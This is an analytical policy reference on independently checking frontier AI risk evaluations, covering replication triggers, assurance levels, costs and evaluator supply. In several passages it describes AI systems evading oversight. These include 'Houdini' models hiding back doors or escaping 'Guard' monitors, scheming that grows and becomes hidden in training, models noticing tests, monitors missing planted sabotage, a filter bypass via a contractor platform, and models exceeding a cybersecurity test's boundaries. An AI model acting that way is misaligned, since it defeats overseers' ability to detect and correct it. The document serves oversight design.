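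Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, gives the best answer to doubts about evaluators' independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge how good the investigation was. An evaluator friendly to the company would then find it harder to hide a weak investigation. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement.

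METR doesn't fully meet this standard itself. When it investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so an outsider could review the work but not re-run it exactly. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). She also said that evaluators use such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

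Cotra also doubts that checking companies' claims should come first, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. On this view, outsiders should spend their time producing new evidence about the risks. That is a fair objection to a law that only required "verification" of whatever a developer had written. It applies less to claims such as "the model succeeded on 6 percent of these tasks", which a law could require developers to make.

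### No power to stop a release

The critics are right that evaluators lack authority. A British bridge project can be held up if a checker's certificate is missing, but no evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can hold up a release in this way. Gyges adds that Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, whereas a company can't opt out of real regulation. Replacing METR with an evaluator that had no ties to the company would not change this.

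Publication gives evaluators some influence. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic's pace led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But a developer might release several models before any new law took effect. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. Anthropic seems to partly agree, since it has set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

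## What an equivalent standard for frontier models could look like

A law requiring outsiders to redo risk estimates would have to specify which results they must redo and when. In other fields, five things tend to trigger a further check.

| Trigger | Reactors | Colliders | Drug trials | Engineering design | Works for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Equipment important to safety | Fear of destroying the Earth | Serious disease can lower the demand | Harm from a failure | Yes |
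| Margin | Result close to the limit | No agreed limit | Result too weak to stand alone | Not used | Partly |
| Novelty | Feature new to the NRC | New machine | Little reason to expect an effect | Unconventional design | Yes, if narrowly defined |
| Departure from accepted method | Alternative that raises fundamental concerns | No accepted method | Outcome that only stands in for patients' health | Exception from the standards | Not yet |
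| Single piece of evidence | Not listed | Reliance on black holes evaporating | One pivotal trial | Not used | Yes |

Consequence is the trigger that carries over best to frontier models, because a developer knows what kind of harm a test concerns before running it. The FDA partly does the reverse, accepting weaker evidence for drugs against serious or rare diseases. A developer who asked for the same leniency for a model that helps biologists find cures would have a weaker case, because patients who take a lightly tested drug accept the risk themselves, whereas the victims of a biological attack would not have agreed to it.

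Margin works less well for deciding which results need an outside check, because it is calculated from the result that might be wrong. In the hacking example, the bug that hid 14 successes also produced the model's 4-point margin. Bridge engineers don't have this problem, since a 60-metre span needs an outside checker however strong the designer calculates it to be.

Almost every frontier release is new in some way, so a broad novelty trigger would apply to nearly all of them. A narrower one could cover a model that crosses a capability threshold, a safeguard that no outsider has attacked, or a new way of accessing the model. Novelty also tends to mean less data. The NRC expects the codes for the newest fuel designs to rest on smaller data sets than those for current fuel, which makes the safety results less certain.

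Departure from an accepted method doesn't work as a trigger here, because AI developers have no accepted method. Engineers have spent decades comparing reactor codes with experiments, but nobody can run an experiment to validate a model of bioterrorism. Companies also replace frontier models within months, so a model has little operating record when its successor arrives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus even on the protocols or scope of an external assessment. Departure from the developer's own earlier method would be a workable substitute. For example, if a company allowed five attempts per task last time and three this time, someone should find out why.

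The concern about relying on a single piece of evidence also applies to frontier models. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the model lacking certain abilities, so one misleading set of tests could have invalidated it.

*Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), part of the British Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, contains another useful trigger: a bridge needs an outside check if its critical elements are "hidden or difficult to inspect". The AI equivalent might be a safety argument that depends on a model's written reasoning, which can omit what drives the model's behaviour.

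### Three possible defaults

The most demanding default would be to redo every safety-critical calculation. Nobody would then have to guess where the mistakes are, or rely on a safety margin that might itself be miscalculated. It would also show how often developers' calculations are wrong. But few people can do this work, and they would spend much of their time on calculations where no plausible error would change the conclusion. For example, if a model succeeds on 1 of 200 tasks and the limit is 20, the scoring script would need to have missed 19 successes for the true count to reach the limit.

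Developers are far from this default. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies partly on whether third parties replicate their evaluations. One company's framework got 10 percent on that item because the company said only that it "may use additional external evaluators".

A second option is to redo a calculation only when it meets a trigger, as the NRC's staff mostly do. This assigns scarce experts to the calculations where a mistake is most likely to change a decision. The main objection is that an error can make a dangerous result look too safe to trigger a check.

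Random selection would reduce that problem with few re-runs. Suppose each result that meets no trigger has a 10 percent chance of an outside re-run. A mistake that affects one result would usually be missed. But if a faulty script scored 20 results, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Whoever re-ran it would still have to rebuild the scoring or read some transcripts to notice the fault.

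The third default is to review everything without redoing any of the calculations. Most of the problems that outsiders have found in frontier-model risk estimates were in the reasoning, such as undefined terms and omitted routes to harm, and recalculating a score would not have exposed them. The collider reviews support the same conclusion. Reviews are also quick enough to do for every new model. The objection is that a reviewer can't see a bug in the software and may not discover what the developer left out.

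None of the three is enough alone. Reviews and recalculations find different mistakes, so it makes sense to review every new frontier model, recalculate the results that meet a trigger, and re-run a random sample of the rest.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed existing proposal. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a developer.

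| Level | Length | Main methods | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Test the model through the developer's interface; read selected documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Months | Re-run a sample of the developer's tests; attack chosen weak points; interview staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
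| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several teams with no shared dependencies; unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware | New methods of evasion; tampered chips |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. "Leading" could mean having produced a model in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

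The levels mainly measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, which is the right scale for fraud but less useful for honest mistakes. Teams with no shared dependencies appear only at AAL-4, alongside measures strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Yet a second team could recalculate one important number without inspecting any chips. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do such audits, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in the outcome.

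The best idea from Brundage and colleagues is to audit the company as a whole, because an auditor who examines only the flagship product can miss a riskier version elsewhere. That danger is real, since Anthropic's contractors used models without the biological filters. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes significantly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, and there should be a fair process for settling the dispute.

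### Tegmark's Compton constant

According to PC Gamer, MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of it. He believes that if several companies calculated it by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

The name refers to the risk figure Arthur Compton supposedly gave for the first atomic bomb test. It is an awkward precedent, since Hans Bethe said Compton had made the figure up. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one Pearl Buck reported.

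The paper shows how such a calculation might work. A "Guard" model tries to stop a "Houdini" model from getting away with something, such as hiding a back door in a computer program. The researchers rate the models from their wins and losses, as chess players are rated. The Guard's chance of winning is then

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in 11. The researchers then calculate what would happen if people used a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, and then used that one to oversee a still stronger one. Every link in the chain has to hold, so they multiply the Guards' chances.

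"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight of a final model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent in the back-door game and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape. The chance of losing control is the remainder, between 48 and 91 percent. At one point the paper equates this chance with the success rate, which must be a slip. PC Gamer reports Tegmark's estimate as 90 percent, close to the chance of losing control in three of the four games.

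The spread shows the difficulty with asking several companies for this number. A company that wanted a low figure could choose debate if each chose its own game, but if they all used the same game, their answers might agree because they shared the game's faults. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, and that they only instructed the models to deceive rather than training them to. The paper doesn't ask several companies to do the calculation.

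A single probability also leaves out how often people take the risk. If each new generation of AI brings a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 6.6 years if a generation lasts a year, and after about 3.3 years if it lasts six months. Companies could therefore agree on the probability for each generation and still disagree about the risk over a given period.

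Tegmark's proposal would be more useful if the companies used different methods and published their reasoning, so that outsiders could investigate why the answers differed. At least one calculation should come from a team that doesn't earn money from the release.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below is this reference's own illustration, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It assumes that some authority can delay a release.

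| Check | Trigger | Who chooses the checkers | Do they work before seeing the developer's answer? | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal check | Every release, and every new internal use | The developer, from staff outside the original team | No | A senior safety official decides and records why |
| External review | New frontier model, new route of access, or weaker safeguard | The developer, from a list the authority approves | Partly: they first list possible routes to harm | The developer answers every objection in writing before release |
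| Re-run of safety-critical results | Changed method, surprising result, or random selection | The authority | Yes, from the data and the written method | The more worrying result stands until someone finds the cause |
| One independent recalculation | The result's 95 percent range reaches the limit, or the case rests on one piece of evidence | The authority | Yes | The same, and the authority rules if the cause stays unclear |
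| Two teams with different methods and new data | The model is past a threshold for mass-casualty harm, and its release relies on safeguards | The authority, from unconnected organisations | Yes, and before seeing each other's | Release waits until both teams have tested a fix, or the authority rejects a finding and explains why |

A model that needs one of the later checks should still get an external review, because someone who recalculates a score may never ask whether the limit is right. The review should come first, just as the NRC tells its staff to understand an applicant's assumptions before they recalculate anything.

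A recalculation is required only when the developer wants to use the result to justify weaker safeguards. A developer that treats its model as past the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, does not have to prove how close the model is to it, but does have to show that its stronger safeguards work.

To keep their work independent, the checkers would deposit their answer with the authority before the developer discloses its own. They can't be completely blind, because they will have read about earlier models and may guess roughly what the developer found. But depositing their answer would stop them from quietly adjusting it to match the developer's.

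Choosing the authority is harder. In Europe it could be the Commission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking unresolved concerns to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government body if that fails. The company bodies could start sooner, but they belong to the organisations whose releases they would delay.

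Some areas may have enough evaluators for a second team. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to bring in several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. To limit shared errors, the authority should compare the evaluators' methods as well as their owners.

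When two scores for a dangerous ability differ, the authority should use the higher valid one rather than the average. A careless evaluator could then delay a release with an inflated score, so the evaluator should have to show, within perhaps two weeks, which runs or attacks produced the difference.

Developers could try to avoid outside checks by dividing a large improvement into minor updates. Six updates that each raise a score by 10 percent raise it by 77 percent in total. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version that outsiders checked, not the last version released. Approval should also expire. Under the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, an approval in principle lasts three years if construction hasn't begun, and any unapproved change to the agreed criteria invalidates it. Three months would be more realistic for a frontier model.

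All of this depends on developers making claims specific enough to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. For example, "no attacker will find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours" is easier to falsify than "the filters block most misuse."

### Three invented releases

Suppose a developer makes a minor update to a model so that it is faster and better at spreadsheets. The updated model succeeds on 2 of 200 hacking tasks, or 1 percent, and the limit is 10 percent. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.6 percent, which is still well below the limit. The filters and the ways people can access the model haven't changed.

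The developer does an internal check and sends the authority a short description of the update. The authority confirms that the update is minor compared with the last version that outsiders checked, and the release goes ahead unless it is randomly selected for a re-run. An independent recalculation would not be worth the effort here, since the model would reach the limit only if the scoring script had missed 18 successes.

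The next model succeeds on 16 of the 200 tasks, or 8 percent. This is just under the limit, but the Wilson interval runs from 5.0 to 12.6 percent. The developer wants to release the model with its existing safeguards, so the release needs an external review and an independent recalculation.

The authority chooses an evaluator, who receives the transcripts but not the score. The evaluator writes new scoring software and counts 23 successes. The two teams then compare their results run by run and find that the developer's script missed five real successes, while the evaluator's counted two failures as successes. Only this comparison gives them the correct total of 21, or 10.5 percent, which means the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before release.

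If the evaluator had also counted 16, the scoring would probably be right, but the interval would still include the limit. With a success rate of 8 percent, it would take about 1,000 tasks to bring the upper end below 10 percent. Recalculation can't replace those extra tasks, so the developer would have to run them or accept the stronger safeguards.

The third model is past a threshold, since it can clearly help a novice make a biological weapon, and its safety rests on safeguards. The developer agrees that it can give this help, so repeating the ability tests would achieve little. The decision depends on whether a determined attacker could get past the filters for long enough to use that help.

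The authority appoints two teams. The first hires experienced attackers, who write their own questions and make 60 serious attempts to find a universal jailbreak, all of which fail. The second runs automated attacks and also lists every route to the model, including those that staff and contractors use. It finds a contractor's testing platform that bypasses the filters.

These results don't conflict, because the first team tested only the public product. The second team's finding stands, and the developer closes the route. Both teams then test the fix before the release.

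Even if neither team had found anything, 60 failed attempts would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 5 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The authority might still allow the release if the developer could detect a jailbreak and close it within days, but it should then ask the teams to test the detection as well.

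### Internal use before release

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and it may never release some models. Checks that begin only at release would miss this internal use. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators to continuously examine how AI agents inside the company are monitored, what permissions the agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

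Testing only the finished model can also miss warning signs from training. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested reportedly rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one part of its training. Scheming can likewise increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who had tested earlier versions would know to look for scheming.

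On the illustrative scale, the first trigger for outside review of an internal model should be a new permission rather than a release date. A model that only answers researchers' questions might need just an internal check. Before the company lets it change important code, use credentials or start its own training runs, an outsider should review the safeguards. If the company relies mainly on monitoring to catch sabotage, the monitoring's failure rate is safety-critical and should be independently recalculated. Suppose the company estimates that its monitoring misses 1 percent of harmful actions, but it misses 20 of the 200 that an evaluator designs and plants. The measured failure rate is 10 percent, ten times the company's estimate, and the company should withhold the new permission until it has fixed the monitoring.

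This would slow some research, since developers want to use a strong model as soon as they have it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test intermediate versions during training, which means much of the work need not cause a delay. They also want access agreed in advance, because investigators who start after an incident can be too late to get what they need. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

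## What independent replication would cost

Evaluators usually disclose how many people worked on an assessment and for how long, but not what it cost. Staff pay is the easiest part to estimate. Computing, trials with human participants and secure access also cost money, and replication can delay a release or expose confidential information.

### Staff

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. That work also produced METR's review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a bigger effort, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce plans to spend six weeks there but doesn't give the size of its team, so the table uses an assumed team of four.

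Suppose a person-year costs $500,000, including salary, benefits, office space and management. That figure is a guess, but it is close to what one regulator, the NRC, charges. Its standard rate of $318 an hour comes to about $570,000 for an 1,800-hour year.

| Assessment | People and time | Person-years | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | 6 people, a day a week for 3 months | 0.3 | $150,000 |
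| Transluce at OpenAI | 4 people (assumed), 6 weeks | 0.46 | $230,000 |
| METR on Anthropic's pace | 2.5 people, 11 weeks | 0.53 | $260,000 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | 2 | $1 million |
| METR's team at Anthropic, per year | 6 people, if full-time | 6 | $3 million |

Anyone who thinks evaluators should earn what AI companies pay can double these figures.

A light check before release costs much less. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. If two people spent three weeks on the testing and writing, the check cost about $58,000.

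The developer's staff also have to spend time on a check. METR's interviews at Anthropic took only a few days of staff time, but someone also had to find the data, explain it and decide what to redact. If one employee who costs $1 million a year had worked on this full-time for eleven weeks, that would have added about $210,000 and nearly doubled the bill.

Donors currently pay for much of this work because METR and Transluce refuse payment, though some other evaluators accept it. The marketing agency Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI gives its outside assessors funding or cheaper computing, and that the amount doesn't depend on what they find.

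### Computing and trials with people

Running the 200 hacking tasks five times each takes 1,000 runs. That costs $20,000 at $20 a run, or $500,000 if the tasks are long enough to cost $500 a run. An independent recalculation can avoid most of this cost by reusing the developer's transcripts.

Repeating every test would be expensive even if each one were cheap. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If each benchmark cost $20,000 to repeat, repeating all 212 would cost about $4.2 million, and repeating a random tenth would cost about $420,000.

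A trial of whether a model helps novices needs participants and graders. Suppose 60 people each spend two eight-hour days writing a plan, at $50 an hour, and experts spend five hours grading each plan, at $300 an hour. Participants would cost $48,000 and graders $90,000. Adding $150,000 for the staff who design and run the trial brings the total to about $290,000. Halving the random error would take four times as many participants and raise the total to about $700,000.

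Laboratory work costs more because it takes longer. Paying 60 novices the same rate for eight weeks would cost $960,000, not counting equipment, laboratory space or supervisors. Even so, a developer could run many such trials for the $48 million that a typical pivotal drug trial costs.

### Secure access and leaks

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers, and they discuss how to protect the developer's data when evaluators work remotely. The alternative is for evaluators to work on site. OpenAI supplies devices and workspace for Transluce's staff after vetting each of them. If vetting, equipment and a desk cost $20,000 a person, a team of six would add $120,000 to the cost of a replication.

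A leak could cost far more than the equipment. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. If an assessment adds a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million, about the same as the staff cost of Apollo's pilot. The chance may be much lower, since these companies already have thousands of employees and an assessment adds only a handful of people. Leaked instructions for making a weapon would harm the public, though, so redacting them is easier to defend than redacting commercial secrets.

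Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the questions got into the training data, the evaluator would have to write new ones, but might not know that they had leaked.

Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so the budget has to cover containing those models.

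A developer can reduce these risks by giving evaluators less access, but then the evaluators may not be able to answer the question. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, in which case two person-years of work would be inconclusive. Anthropic made a smaller cut during METR's assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety.

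### Pricing the illustrative scale

These efforts give rough prices for the checks on the illustrative scale.

| Check | Assumed staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal check | 2 people, 1 week | – | $20,000 |
| External review | As for DeepMind's safety case | – | $150,000 |
| Re-run | 2 people, 2 weeks | $20,000 for computing | $60,000 |
| Independent recalculation | As for METR on Anthropic's pace | $40,000 for computing | $300,000 |
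| Two teams, new data | Two teams like Apollo's | $800,000 | $2.8 million |

The $800,000 consists of $360,000 for 60 attackers working 40 hours each at $150 an hour, $240,000 for secure access for twelve people, and $200,000 for computing. The cost estimate for the recalculation is probably too high, because METR was investigating a whole company's progress, and rescoring 200 transcripts is a much smaller job.

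Training a model costs far more than these checks, though public figures are poor. *Apollo Research*, a wiki page of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a forecast that GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Even the low figure is about 9,000 times the price of the most expensive check, $2.8 million. If training cost only $1 billion, that check would still add less than 0.3 percent. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $2.8 million in about two and a half hours.

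The direct cost is a weak objection to checking frontier models. The same cost would burden a small company or a university much more than a frontier developer, which is a reason to limit the expensive checks to models past a danger threshold.

### Delay

Waiting for the check can cost far more than the check itself. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A developer whose annualized revenue grew at that eightfold rate, from $10 billion to $80 billion over a year, would take in about $34 billion that year. If a two-week delay pushed all of that growth back by two weeks, the developer would lose about $2.6 billion, nearly a thousand times the price of the two-team check.

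That is an upper bound, and the real cost is probably much lower, because customers keep paying for the old model while they wait and much of the growth doesn't depend on any particular release date. But even 1 percent of that amount would be $26 million, still many times what the evaluators would cost.

Delay would also keep customers from using a better model, which might help a researcher find a treatment sooner or help a company fix security holes before someone exploits them. The safety check could also help the least careful developers. If a careful developer waits and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may win the customers, and as Todd notes, more revenue means more money for computing.

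The size of this effect depends on what stops during the delay. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

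If that is right, the six-week wait changed the timing of dangerous capabilities by about two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the wait. A two-week hold on a finished model should change it even less, since the developer can go on training the next one. This equally weakens the claim that checks would let someone else take the lead and the hope that they would delay dangerous capabilities by much, so the justification for the checks has to be the mistakes they find.

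Most of the work can also start before the model is finished. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR calls for periodic assessments of internal use. Evaluators who are already on site can write their tasks, learn the company's systems and settle disputes about access months before a release. Finding a problem early is also cheaper, as it would have been at Diablo Canyon before PG&E poured the concrete.

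Some work has to happen late, because the developer may change its filters in the last week and an evaluator can't test the final filters before they exist. METR's ten business days seem a reasonable allowance for that. A rule requiring every developer to allow this time would remove most of the advantage of skipping it, except for developers in countries without the rule.

### When a check is worth the money

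A check pays for itself if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × h × L

Here C is the cost of the check, p₀ the chance of an undetected flaw without it, p₁ the chance with it, h the chance of serious harm if there is such a flaw, and L the size of the loss.

Take a check that costs $2 million, which is what two teams like Apollo's would cost in staff alone. Suppose it lowers the chance of an undetected flaw from 10 to 2 percent, and a flaw leads to serious harm one time in a thousand. Then

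L = 2,000,000 / (0.08 × 0.001) = $25 billion

The check is worth buying if the harm would cost more than $25 billion, which equals 2,500 deaths if each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

| What changes | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 billion |
| Check costs $300,000 | $3.75 billion |
| Check and a delay together cost $102 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Flaws fall only from 10 to 5 percent | $40 billion |
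| Flaws fall only from 10 to 9 percent | $200 billion |
| Harm follows one flaw in 100 | $2.5 billion |
| Harm follows one flaw in 100,000 | $2.5 trillion |

An evaluator that shared half of the developer's errors could do no better than the 5 percent row. The 9 percent row is closer to the result of re-running a faulty script. Mistakes are harder to find in a second check, because the first has already caught the easy ones. If the second check costs the same and finds a fifth of what remains, it lowers the chance of a flaw from 2 to 1.6 percent, and the break-even loss is $500 billion.

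GovAI's bioterrorism model implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or a loss of $14 trillion at $10 million a death. The $2 million check would be worth its cost if as few as one flaw in 560,000 led to such an epidemic. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused a much smaller loss, about $2 billion in the UK. Preventing a loss of that size would justify spending only $160,000, which would cover a review or a re-run.

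The least certain input is h, for the same reason that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument was the weak point in Ord and colleagues' calculation. It also depends on what counts as a flaw. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. Anyone who counts such gaps as flaws should set the chance of a flaw well above 10 percent and the chance of harm well below one in a thousand. If the check lowered the chance of a flaw from 50 to 10 percent and the chance of harm were one in 10,000, the break-even loss would be $50 billion, only twice as much as before.

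The rule also assumes that someone acts on the result. If the developer ignores half of what the evaluators find, the break-even loss doubles. Evaluators can be wrong, too. If a false alarm would delay a release at a cost of $100 million, a 5 percent chance of one adds $5 million to the expected cost, more than the check itself costs. That strengthens the case for requiring evaluators to justify a worrying result quickly.

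A developer that counted only its own losses would buy too few checks, because it can lose no more than it is worth, while an epidemic would cost everyone else far more. If the most a company could lose is $100 billion, the $2 million check is worth its price to the company only if at least one flaw in 4,000 leads to disaster. For the public, the figure was one in 560,000. If the true rate is between those two figures, the company would turn down a check that the public would want, even if both had done the arithmetic correctly.

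### Whether there are enough evaluators

Suppose six developers each release four frontier models a year. Every model gets an internal check, an external review and one re-run, half need a recalculation, and a third need a check by two teams. This would take about $32 million and 47 person-years of outside work a year, two-thirds of it for the two-team checks.

METR's recent $71 million in commitments would cover that cost for two years, so the funding is obtainable. Finding staff is harder, because METR's 35 or so employees also build tests and do research. The Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of third-party assessors "relatively nascent".

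Apollo's experience suggests that evaluators can grow if they have steady funding. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that Apollo had hired five people in six months and that its first choices had all accepted. Its leaders were spending a lot of their time looking for long-term donors. At that pace one organisation would need almost five years to hire 47 people, but several organisations could do it in a year or two. But the AI companies compete for the same people. One member of METR's team at Anthropic disclosed turning down a job offer from the company.

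Apollo Research also argues that an outside group can gather rare skills and use them at several developers, whereas no single developer has much commercial reason to build expertise in detecting scheming. Sharing a group this way would save money. But if one small group checks every developer with the same tests, a fault in those tests affects them all, so developers shouldn't share the second team to save money.

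More staff won't help much if developers don't give them access. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that outside evaluators, including the US government's, lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

AI can do some of the work. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis. If analysis took half of the 27.5 person-weeks and AI made that half five times as fast, the assessment would take 16.5 person-weeks, and the staff cost would fall from about $260,000 to $160,000. Even instantaneous analysis would only halve the original cost, because people would still have to interview staff, negotiate access and argue about redactions. Checking the AI's work would use up some of the saving, especially if the AI is the developer's own model, which may share the errors the evaluators are looking for.
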